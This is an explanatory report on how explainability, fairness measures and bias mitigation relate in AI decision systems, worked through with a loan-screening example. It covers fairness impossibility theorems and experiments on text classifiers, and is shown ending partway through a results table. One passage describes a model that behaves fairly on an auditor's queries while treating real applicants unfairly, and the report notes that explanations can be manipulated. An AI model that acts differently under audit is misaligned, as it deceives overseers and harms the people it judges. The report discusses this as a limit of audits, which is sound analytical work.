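# Explainability, fairness and bias mitigation in AI: whether improving one improves the others

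## What the four properties mean and how they could affect one another

Governments, companies and researchers ask for explainability, fairness, bias mitigation and social responsibility in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a public benefit or a diagnosis. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an account of why a system produced an output. Fairness concerns how the system treats people from different groups. Bias mitigation is any change that aims to reduce unfair treatment, and social responsibility is what the organisation running the system owes the people it affects. Published principles for AI usually name several of these together. *Beyond XAI* (2023), for example, cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of principles that address explainability also address fairness. Naming the properties together does not show that improving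 one improves the others, which may be true of only some pairs.

### A model that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank knows each personal loan applicant's income, account balance, existing debts, length of employment, age and postcode, and has a short written statement of what the loan is for. The bank uses records of past loans to train a machine-learning model, a program that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of repayment as a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.7.

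An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly. If the bank's model is a table of points, with some for income above a certain level and some for five years in the same job, a loan officer can add up the points and see exactly why an applicant fell short. If the model combines hundreds of decision trees, or is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, nobody can read it that way. The bank can then only offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

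One post-hoc method trains a simple stand-in model to imitate the opaque one. The stand-in's fidelity is the share of the original's decisions it reproduces, so a stand-in that agrees with the original on 950 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 95%. Other forms of explanation that recur in research on fairness are attributions, counterfactual explanations and extracted rationales.

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from cooperative game theory for sharing winnings among players. It compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of a feature, and averages that difference over all the combinations of other features that could already be known (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). For example, an applicant might score 0.40 when the average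 applicant scores 0.70, with income and balance as the only features. Knowing her income alone moves the expected score to 0.60, and knowing her balance alone moves it to 0.55. Income therefore lowers the expected score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes after balance, an average of 0.125. The same calculation gives 0.175 for balance, and the two together account for the whole shortfall of 0.30. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on inputs similar to one applicant's.

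Analysts can also average attributions over all applicants, but this can lose detail. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes an analysis of US mortgage data in which race appeared to have little influence across the full sample but a great deal among applications for large loans.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. Such an explanation needs no access to the model's internals and points the applicant towards something to do, but it is easy to read too much into it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagined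 a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that saving more than the target cannot hurt and that being two years older makes no difference. She may also assume that the same advice holds for people much like her. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation.

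The third form, the extracted rationale, applies to text. It is a snippet of the input that supports the output, such as the phrase "between jobs" in an applicant's written statement. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) collected text datasets in which people had marked such snippets, so that researchers could compare a model's rationales with human ones. It also included measures of whether the model had relied on its own rationales at all.

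Whether an explanation agrees with human reasons and whether it shows what the model relied on are separate properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation on the loan officer's screen is "high existing debts". The explanation is plausible because the officer might give the same reason, but it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it.

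Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe a complex model's "true" reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the usual tests. When an explanation highlights words, researchers delete those words and check whether the model's confidence falls, then keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. When an explanation is free text, they insert a word into the input that changes the prediction and check whether the explanation mentions it. Each test has weaknesses. Deleting words, for example, can leave unnatural text unlike anything in the training data. When Sun trained language models to do better on one test of their step-by-step reasoning, they did not consistently improve on other tests. So calling an explanation faithful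 usually means that it passed a particular test.

### Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness means equality between groups on a chosen measure, and the choice of measure matters. The invented figures below cover 400 applicants to the bank, 200 from group A and 200 from group B.

| What the applicant would do, and what the bank decides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (correct) | 96 | 48 |
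| Would repay, refused (wrong) | 24 | 32 |
| Would default, approved (wrong) | 24 | 12 |
| Would default, refused (correct) | 56 | 108 |
| All applicants | 200 | 200 |

A positive prediction here is an approval. Four measures follow from the counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Name for equality on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: approved ÷ all applicants | 120/200 = 60% | 60/200 = 30% | Statistical (or demographic) parity |
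| False positive rate: approved ÷ all who would default | 24/80 = 30% | 12/120 = 10% | Part of equalised odds |
| False negative rate: refused ÷ all who would repay | 24/120 = 20% | 32/80 = 40% | Equal opportunity; part of equalised odds |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 96/120 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% | Predictive parity |

Equalised odds requires both error rates to match. In this example, the bank's approvals are equally reliable for both groups, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is twice as likely to be refused as one from group A. The bank cannot equalise every measure at once. To reach a selection rate of 60% in group B, it would have to approve 120 people, of whom at most 80 would repay, so the share of correct approvals could not exceed 67%. This conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay (60% in group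 A and 40% in group B). General proofs show that fairness measures conflict when base rates differ.

In practice the bank would not have the full table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In other settings a positive prediction is unfavorable to the person. For example, when a system flags benefit claims for fraud, the false positive rate is the share of honest claimants it flags.

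None of these measures covers what refused applicants must do to be approved next time. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that even when a model approves groups at equal rates, the rejected members of one group can need to improve much more than those of another. The figures in the table would be the same even if refused applicants in group A typically needed another $2,000 in savings and those in group B another $10,000.

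### Individual unfairness and proxies

Averages over groups can also hide unequal treatment of individual applicants. In this report, individual unfairness means the change in a model's output when only the person's group changes. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured it in hate-speech detectors by swapping the words that identify a group. The measure is the absolute difference between the model's probability for its original prediction and the average probability for that prediction after swapping in each of the other groups. For the loan model, changing "my husband" to "my wife" in the written statement might move the score from 0.74 to 0.68. The individual unfairness would be 0.06, and with a threshold of 0.7, the change would lead to a refusal. The broader principle of individual fairness is that similar people should get similar outcomes.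 Formally, the difference between two people's outputs must not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the people, and someone has to decide which differences count.

The swap is simple to carry out but hard to interpret. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts two statements about Nora, whose mortgage application fails: that she would have got the loan if her income were higher, and that she would have got it if she were not Latina. The second requires imagining Nora with a different ethnicity and everything else the same, and the paper disputes whether a social category can be changed without changing anything else about a person. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, add a statistical objection: changing an applicant's race while keeping the same postcode may produce a profile that almost nobody in the population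 has. They instead match each applicant to a real person from the other group with similar finances and the same recorded outcome.

Such a comparison can cover the reasons for decisions as well as their outcomes. In Popoola and Sheppard's illustration, two applicants with nearly identical finances both get a loan, one mainly because of credit score and income, the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. A check on outcomes alone would miss this difference.

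The bank might try to avoid the problem by withholding protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids or restricts discrimination. If nothing in the record refers to the applicant's group, the measured individual unfairness is zero by construction. The group gaps in the table can still remain because of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity where people of different ethnicities live in different districts. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguished having a proxy from discriminating by one, which generally requires that the model uses the feature. A postcode that is in the file but doesn't affect the score is only a potential problem. Dropping the postcode may not help much, since a combination of other features can carry the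 same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) adds that if the outcome being predicted is itself associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

### Where bias mitigation acts

Developers can try to reduce bias before, during or after training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that covered methods for changing the data, 212 for changing the training and 56 for changing the outputs, with some covering more than one.

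Reweighting is a typical change to the data. Suppose the 400 people in the table were the bank's training records. Repayment is linked to group in those records, because 120 people in group A repaid and 80 in group B did. Without that link, 100 people in each group would have repaid. The bank can therefore give each repayer in group B a weight of 100/80 = 1.25 and each repayer in group A a weight of 100/120, or about 0.83, and swap the two weights for defaulters. The two groups then have the same weighted repayment rate, and the model trains on the weighted records.

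*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an adversary as an example of a change to the training itself. The adversary is a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first model is trained to make the second less accurate. Changes to the outputs leave the model as it is and usually move the threshold. The bank could lower the threshold for group B until it approves 64 of the group's 80 creditworthy applicants. This would cut the group's false negative rate from 40% to 20%, the same as group A's, but the bank would probably also approve more people who default.

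Bias mitigation aims to reduce unfairness but doesn't always succeed, so the bank has to measure the result afterwards. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight standard tasks. Fairness improved in 46% of the scenarios. In 25%, fairness and predictive performance both got worse.

Part of the reason is that people design a method to improve one measure and then judge it by another. Wang and colleagues trained a hate-speech detector on extra copies of its examples with the group words swapped. For race, the average individual unfairness score fell from 3.17 to 0.50, as intended, but the gap in false negative rates between posts concerning Black and white people grew from about 10 percentage points to about 18. A method can also worsen the measure it is meant to improve. In Popoola and Sheppard's experiments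 on US income data, a correction aimed at equalised odds left an average gap of 0.351 between men and women, compared with 0.124 without correction. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten language models and found that reducing bias along one dimension, such as gender, often changed it along others, such as religion or race.

How the gap narrows also matters. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight bias mitigation methods on tabular data, the kind a bank holds, and found that they tended to raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate and lower the advantaged group's. In lending, this means that some applicants who would have got a loan no longer do, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show how many.

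### Social responsibility as a set of actions

Social responsibility is the least precise of the four terms, and the most useful way to define it is by what the organisation does. A responsible bank would test its approval and error rates by group before launch and keep testing them afterwards. It would consult the people likely to be affected and tell applicants that a model scores them. Refused applicants could appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. If the bank found that it had wrongly refused people, it would put that right.

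Only some of this work needs explanations. An applicant has to know the basis for a refusal to dispute it, but even a perfect explanation is of little use to her if nobody will hear the appeal. Responsibility also affects who has to understand the explanation, and Günther and colleagues want that to be the provider. In their sample "explanation card", built on German credit data, the applicant learns that saving 100 Deutschmarks would secure the loan, but only as long as she does not open a checking account. She also learns that a change of job or in the number of her dependants could alter the outcome. A bank has to check how its model behaves before it can issue such a card.

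### Separating the claims

"Explainability improves fairness" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each. Applied to the loan model, they come to this:

- Explanations help developers find bias. The attribution for postcode would have to be high when postcode is standing in for ethnicity, and developers would have to notice.
- Explanations help developers remove bias. A change they make because of an explanation would have to narrow a measured gap without opening another.
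- Explanations help users resist bias. Loan officers who see them would have to override the model's wrong recommendations more often than its right ones.
- Explanations help affected people contest decisions. A refused applicant would have to be able to spot an error and get it corrected.
- Explanations make a system seem fair. This is a claim about opinion, and it can be true of a system that discriminates.
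- Fairer models are easier to explain. Here the influence runs the other way, from fairness to explainability.

The research literature has often run such claims together. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, set out to sort them. They began with 1,003 records published since 2016, filtered these down to 122 articles, and followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 175. They then extracted what each article claimed about explainable AI and fairness, noted what kind of evidence stood behind it, and grouped the statements until they had seven recurring claims:

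1. Explainable AI helps achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense.
2. It enables people to report on formal fairness, meaning fairness as a formula defines it.
3. It enables people to analyse where formal unfairness comes from.
4. It enables people to reduce formal unfairness.
5. It informs people's own judgement of whether a system is fair.
6. It improves people's perceptions of fairness.
7. It enables people to put their own, informal ideas of fairness into practice.

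The first of Deck and colleagues' three complaints was vagueness. Some articles treated explainability as a precondition of fairness and others as a guarantee of it, without saying which kind of fairness they meant or who would benefit. Both claims have counterexamples. Anyone with the decisions and outcomes can compute the rates in the loan table without any explanation, and people can still find a fully transparent model unfair.

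They also found that many articles gave no moral reasons for their standard of fairness. Articles commonly counted any use of a protected attribute as unfair, though using one can sometimes help a disadvantaged group. For example, college applicants who can afford coaching and repeat attempts get higher test scores, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that ignores group membership cannot adjust for this difference.

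The last complaint was that the claims did not match what the methods can do. Several articles took a low attribution for sex or ethnicity as evidence of equal selection rates. Deck and colleagues answer that low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates. The loan model can put no weight on ethnicity and still reproduce its effect through postcode. Where base rates differ, equal selection rates may require the model to take group into account. They add that some explanation methods can be deliberately manipulated.

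The survey classifies claims and does not estimate how often they are true. Its search dates from September 2022, so it covers little of the work on language models that write out their reasoning. Only 29 of the 175 articles studied human subjects, even though the last three claims on the list are about what people judge, feel and do. By comparison, 84 evaluated a method on data and 76 were conceptual (some articles did more than one). Deck and colleagues ask anyone making a claim on the list to name the explanation method, the kind of fairness, the mechanism and the person who benefits.

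All seven claims are about how explanation affects fairness, not whether fairer models are easier to explain. The loan model gives some reason to doubt that they are, because using a separate threshold for each group narrows one gap but adds a rule that the bank must explain.

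## What mathematical results prove about simple and fair models

A bank can make its loan model easier to read by using fewer facts about each applicant. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that when one group is disadvantaged in a particular sense, there is always a more complex rule that is more accurate and better for that group. Their theorems cover a specific kind of simplicity, which not every interpretable model has.

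### How simplifying a rule can harm a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan start with a true score, a function f that gives each applicant's real merit from a list of yes-or-no features. Two people with the same features have the same true score whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in how common each combination of features is. Group B is disadvantaged if its members become scarcer, relative to group A's, with every step up in the true score. Write μ(x, A) for the share of the population that belongs to group A and has features x. Whenever f(x) > f(x′), the condition requires that

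μ(x, A) / μ(x, B) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, B).

A rule simplifies f by sorting applicants into cells and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average true score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open (for example, "high income, anything else") and at least one cell merges people whose true scores differ. Dropping variables or using a short decision tree produces such cells. The bank then ranks applicants by their assigned scores and approves them from the top. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure the result by its efficiency, the average true score of the people approved, and its equity, the share of them who come from group B.

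They proved two things:

- Every simple rule can be improved. Some more complex rule is at least as good on efficiency and equity however many people the bank approves, and for some number of approvals it is better on both.
- Simplification creates a reason to use group membership. If a rule ignores group and merges people with different true scores, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. A bank that knew the true scores would gain no efficiency from knowing the group.

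For example, suppose the true score is (x1 + x2)/2, where x1 is 1 for applicants with a high income and x2 is 1 for those who have spent five years in the same job. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. At both income levels, 80% of group A and 40% of group B have spent five years in the same job.

| High income (x1) | Five years in job (x2) | True score | Group A | Group B | A per B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
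| 1 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 32 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 0.27 |

The last column falls from row to row, as the disadvantage condition requires. (The theorems exclude ties, so strictly speaking the 0.5 in the second row has to be a hair higher than the one in the third.)

A rule that uses only income gives all 110 high earners the same score, 0.81. Their average true score is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. A bank can therefore make its scores more accurate by adding the group label, which raises the group A applicants to 0.9 and lowers the group B applicants to 0.7, including the 20 whose true score is 1. Among low earners, adding the label also splits a shared score of 0.29 into 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for group B.

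If the bank can make only 60 loans and chooses by lot among people with equal scores, the average results are as follows.

| Rule | Average true score of those approved | Approved from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.81 | 27 |
| Income and group | 0.90 | 0 |
| Income only, but B applicants with both features go first | 0.84 | 33 |
| Full true score | 1.00 | 18 |

The third rule beats the income-only rule on both measures, which is the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees. The fourth rule is the most accurate possible, but it approves fewer people from group B than the income-only rule does, so more detail doesn't automatically help the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found the same in their own worked example.

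The third rule improves both measures because it puts B applicants ahead of A applicants with identical features. No rule that ignored group could do so here, because raising the average means approving more people with both features, and group B's share is smallest among them. So the theorem guarantees a better rule only if the bank can use group membership to help group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this by arguing that many such distinctions, such as coming from a poorer area, are legal to use, and that lawmakers need to know what is lost by banning the use of the others.

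The general proof works similarly. In a merged cell that contains both groups, some B applicants have a true score above the cell's average, and the bank can rank them separately and higher. If each merged cell contains only one group, the proof may move A applicants down instead. It moves only a small fraction of the people who share a profile, which amounts to a lottery among identical applicants. The result on group membership follows more directly. Under the disadvantage condition, the average true score in any merged cell that ignores group is higher for its A members than for its B members, so splitting the cell by group always places its A members above its B members.

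If the bank can use only one fact about each applicant, group membership can predict the true score better than a feature the score depends on. Suppose the true score is 1 for applicants with at least two of three features and 0 for everyone else, and that each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group B. If the bank approves the half of applicants who have one of the features, their average true score is 0.91. If it approves only group A, the average is 0.97.

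Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. They cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew where such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied on race instead.

A lower average in group B is not enough to meet the disadvantage condition. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, the average true score is 0.182 in the better-off group and 0.174 in group B, but group B has more people at the very top. When a rule uses only one of the two features, group B has the higher average both among people with that feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Adding the group label then helps group B, and the simple rule that uses the label cannot be improved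 on both measures at once.

The theorems also assume that the true score is known. A real bank has only records of past loans, and a complex model trained on them may estimate the true score badly, so the theorems do not show that such a model would beat a simple one. They also leave out the benefit of being able to read and audit a rule, a benefit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge.

### Whether interpretable models have to lose detail

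A points table that adds up contributions from many features can be interpretable and still give nearly every applicant a different score, rather than merging people into a few cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether their results extend to such linear models.

A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each feature, such as how the score changes as income rises, and adds up their values. A loan officer can look at each curve on its own. A basic additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another, such as debt mattering only when income is low.

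Rudin called it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, particularly where the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicted rearrest equally well. Rudin also noted that with so many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error on file, so two identical people may get different bail decisions.

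She also argued that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team could read the models, which helped them find faults in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors distinguished interpretability from sparsity, which means using very few features or rules. They saw no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but thought accuracy and sparsity almost always trade off, particularly in extremely small models. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results, because dropping features makes a model group different people together.

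Recent tests on tabular data support Rudin in many cases but not all. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, is one of the strongest interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found it among the best on regression tasks, which predict a quantity instead of a category. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), it had a better average rank on a collection of regression datasets than XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that combines many trees. Adding selected feature interactions to additive models narrowed the remaining gap with opaque models.

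*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that a transformer, a type of neural network, was about as accurate as a version of it designed to show each feature's separate effect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but do worse where complicated interactions between features dominate.

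The size of the loss depends on the dataset and the interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several interpretable models with XGBoost on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On a second, logistic regression scored 0.224, a single decision tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. The paper's own method, a neural network with interpretable internal features, scored 0.634 on the second dataset, but on a third it scored 0.878 while XGBoost scored 0.942.

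So a bank has to test both interpretable and more complex models on its own data to find out whether the interpretable ones are less accurate. It also has to compare their errors by group, because a small loss in overall accuracy can come mostly from extra errors on one group.

### Why fairness measures conflict in any model

Some limits on fairness apply to both simple and complex models. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that the disparity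 followed from the difference in reoffending rates between the two groups.

Here a positive prediction is a high-risk rating. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that Np of them reoffend. With a false negative rate of FNR, the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) people. Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every person flagged correctly, the tool therefore flags (1 − precision)/precision people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

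FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends on the base rate alone. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of those who reoffend) | 400 | 160 |
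| Wrongly flagged (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

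Chouldechova also showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence length between groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in their chances of being flagged. In the table above, if the rating adds 12 months, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 1.8 months more in the group with the higher base rate than in the other group.

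Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no ratings. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive (here, to reoffend), and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to be positive have the same average score in both groups.
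- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out to be negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of positive people in it, which is Np. Let y be the average score of positive people and x the average score of negative people. Then N(1 − p)x + Npy = Np, which rearranges to

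(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The balance conditions require the average score of negative people, x, and the average score of positive people, y, to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, then x/(1 − y) equals p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate, so p must also be the same in both groups. For example, if positive people average 0.7 in both groups, negative people must average 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 but only 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0.

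Kleinberg and colleagues showed that all three conditions can hold even approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. But if a designer gives up calibration, both balance conditions can hold at once.

These results show that when base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, the groups cannot be equal on every measure at once (a yes-or-no tool that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception). They do not show that narrowing one gap always widens another. In the loan example from the previous section, the bank approved 48 of group B's 80 creditworthy applicants and 12 of its 120 likely defaulters. Suppose better information about group B, such as rent payment records, now lets the bank approve 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 120.

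| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The change narrows three gaps and widens none. The bank could have achieved this by lowering group B's threshold alone only if its old scores already separated the extra creditworthy applicants from the likely defaulters this well. The false positive rates still differ, and Chouldechova's identity shows that they must whenever the two groups have equal values in the last two rows but different base rates.

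The theorems apply no matter how the scores are produced, even if a human judge assigns them. An interpretable model is therefore subject to the same conflict as an opaque one, and no explanation can remove it.

### Whether fair explanation is impossible to verify

Popoola and Sheppard make broader claims that bring explanation into these conflicts. They claim that nobody can show from observed data alone, without assumptions about cause and effect, that a model's explanations are fair. They also claim that fairness, accuracy and explainability form a three-way conflict, or trilemma.

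Under one definition, explanations are fair if, among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task, the distribution of explanations is the same in each group. Relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. A proposition based on this definition covers explanation methods that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For any such method, there is a model with fair explanations and one with unfair explanations that the method cannot tell apart.

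They support this with a sketch of a proof in which someone builds a model that treats real applicants unfairly but behaves like a fair model on the inputs an auditor sends it. The auditor sees only the fair behaviour, so the explanations are the same as for a model that really is fair. The argument is sound if the auditor's inputs differ from real applications and the model can distinguish the two, but this condition is missing from the proposition. An auditor who could submit real applications without being recognised would not be fooled in this way.

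The sketch therefore supports the conclusion that passing an audit that only queries the model does not guarantee the model is fair, because it may behave differently on other inputs. It does not show that such audits usually fail. Popoola and Sheppard make the stronger claim that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", which means judging members of different groups by the same criteria. They acknowledge that the earlier work they build on demonstrated particular attacks but did not prove a universal impossibility.

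They argue for the causal claim but do not prove it. They reason that fairness depends on what an applicant's explanation would have been had she belonged to another group, but the data include each person in only one group. This is a general problem in causal inference, and they conclude that even unlimited data would not solve it.

However, their definition of fair explanations compares different people who share the same relevant features. An analyst can estimate that from data if each group has enough such people. Causal assumptions are needed earlier, to decide which features are relevant and which are proxies. They are also needed to ask how one person would have been treated in another group because, as with Nora's mortgage, changing only her group doesn't specify what else would have been different. A weaker version of the claim is therefore true, that data alone cannot determine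 which comparison is fair.

The trilemma, as Popoola and Sheppard describe it, is that no model can maximise predictive performance, fair outcomes and procedural fairness all at once. Procedural fairness here means that explanations are similar across groups, not that people can understand the model. An opaque model could satisfy it while a short table of points did not.

The evidence for the trilemma is experimental, whereas Chouldechova's identity holds for every dataset. The trilemma's proponents cite studies in which optimising any two of the three aims violated the third in most cases. Elsewhere they call the trilemma an empirical finding, say that the best solutions for pairs of aims need not conflict, and report experiments in which outcomes and explanations became fairer together.

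Mathematically, the most accurate model that meets a fairness requirement cannot be more accurate, on the data used to choose it, than the most accurate model without the requirement. But the requirement can leave accuracy unchanged, and the restricted model may even do better on new applicants if the requirement stops it from learning accidental patterns. Experiments are needed to measure how much fairness and accuracy conflict in practice.

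## Experiments that train for one property and measure the other

A direct way to test whether fairness and explainability improve together is to train a model for one and measure both. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) did this with language models that classify text in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*. They concluded that the two properties are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not improve the other. Their results show that one can improve without the other, but the experiment was too small and noisy to show that the properties are unrelated.

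### Training the same text classifier for fairness or for explanations

The first dataset has 10,000 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. The model has to identify each person's occupation, and a fair model does so equally well for men and women. In the training data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. The second dataset has 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reads the facts of a case and predicts which of five articles of the human rights convention the state violated. The two groups compared for fairness are cases against Eastern European states, which make up 80% of the training cases, and cases against other states.

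Brandl and colleagues started from one pretrained language model, RoBERTa, and trained it further in nine ways. One version learned only the task. Five added a bias mitigation method:

- Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group in each class, such as male nurses.
- Neutralisation replaces gendered pronouns and titles with neutral ones, and personal names with a placeholder. It has no obvious equivalent for the court cases, so they used it only on the biographies.
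- Group-robust training also balances the groups, then gives more weight to the group on which the model does worse.
- Spectral decoupling penalises extreme output scores, on the theory that an overconfident model is relying on a few easy clues.
- Debiased focal loss trains a second model to predict when the first will be right, and penalises the first where its success is easy to predict.

The remaining three versions used rationale extraction, which splits the model into a selector and a predictor. The selector picks out a set number of words (whole paragraphs in the court cases), and the predictor classifies the text from that selection alone. Two of the three add another predictor during training to improve the selector's choices.

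The fairness measure is the gap between the two groups' F1 scores. An F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the model identifies. Each group's score here is the average over the five classes, out of 100.

Agreement with human rationales is the share of human-marked words that also appear among the model's top-scoring words. People had marked words in only 100 of the biographies, and an automatic method produced the reference rationales for the court cases. Brandl and colleagues measured faithfulness with the usual test of keeping only the top-ranked words. One larger model made all the predictions, so that all nine versions were tested the same way.

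| Training method | Gap, biographies | Faithfulness | Agreement | Gap, court cases | Faithfulness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.0 | 88.5 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 |
| Oversampling | 3.7 | 88.0 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| Neutralisation | 4.2 | 88.0 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| Group-robust training | 2.2 | 88.4 | 48.8 | 3.0 | 77.9 | 49.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 1.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 | 2.9 | 78.8 | 49.9 |
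| Debiased focal loss | 1.9 | 87.3 | 45.5 | 0.5 | 78.2 | 49.2 |
| Rationale extraction, basic | 1.7 | 78.1 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
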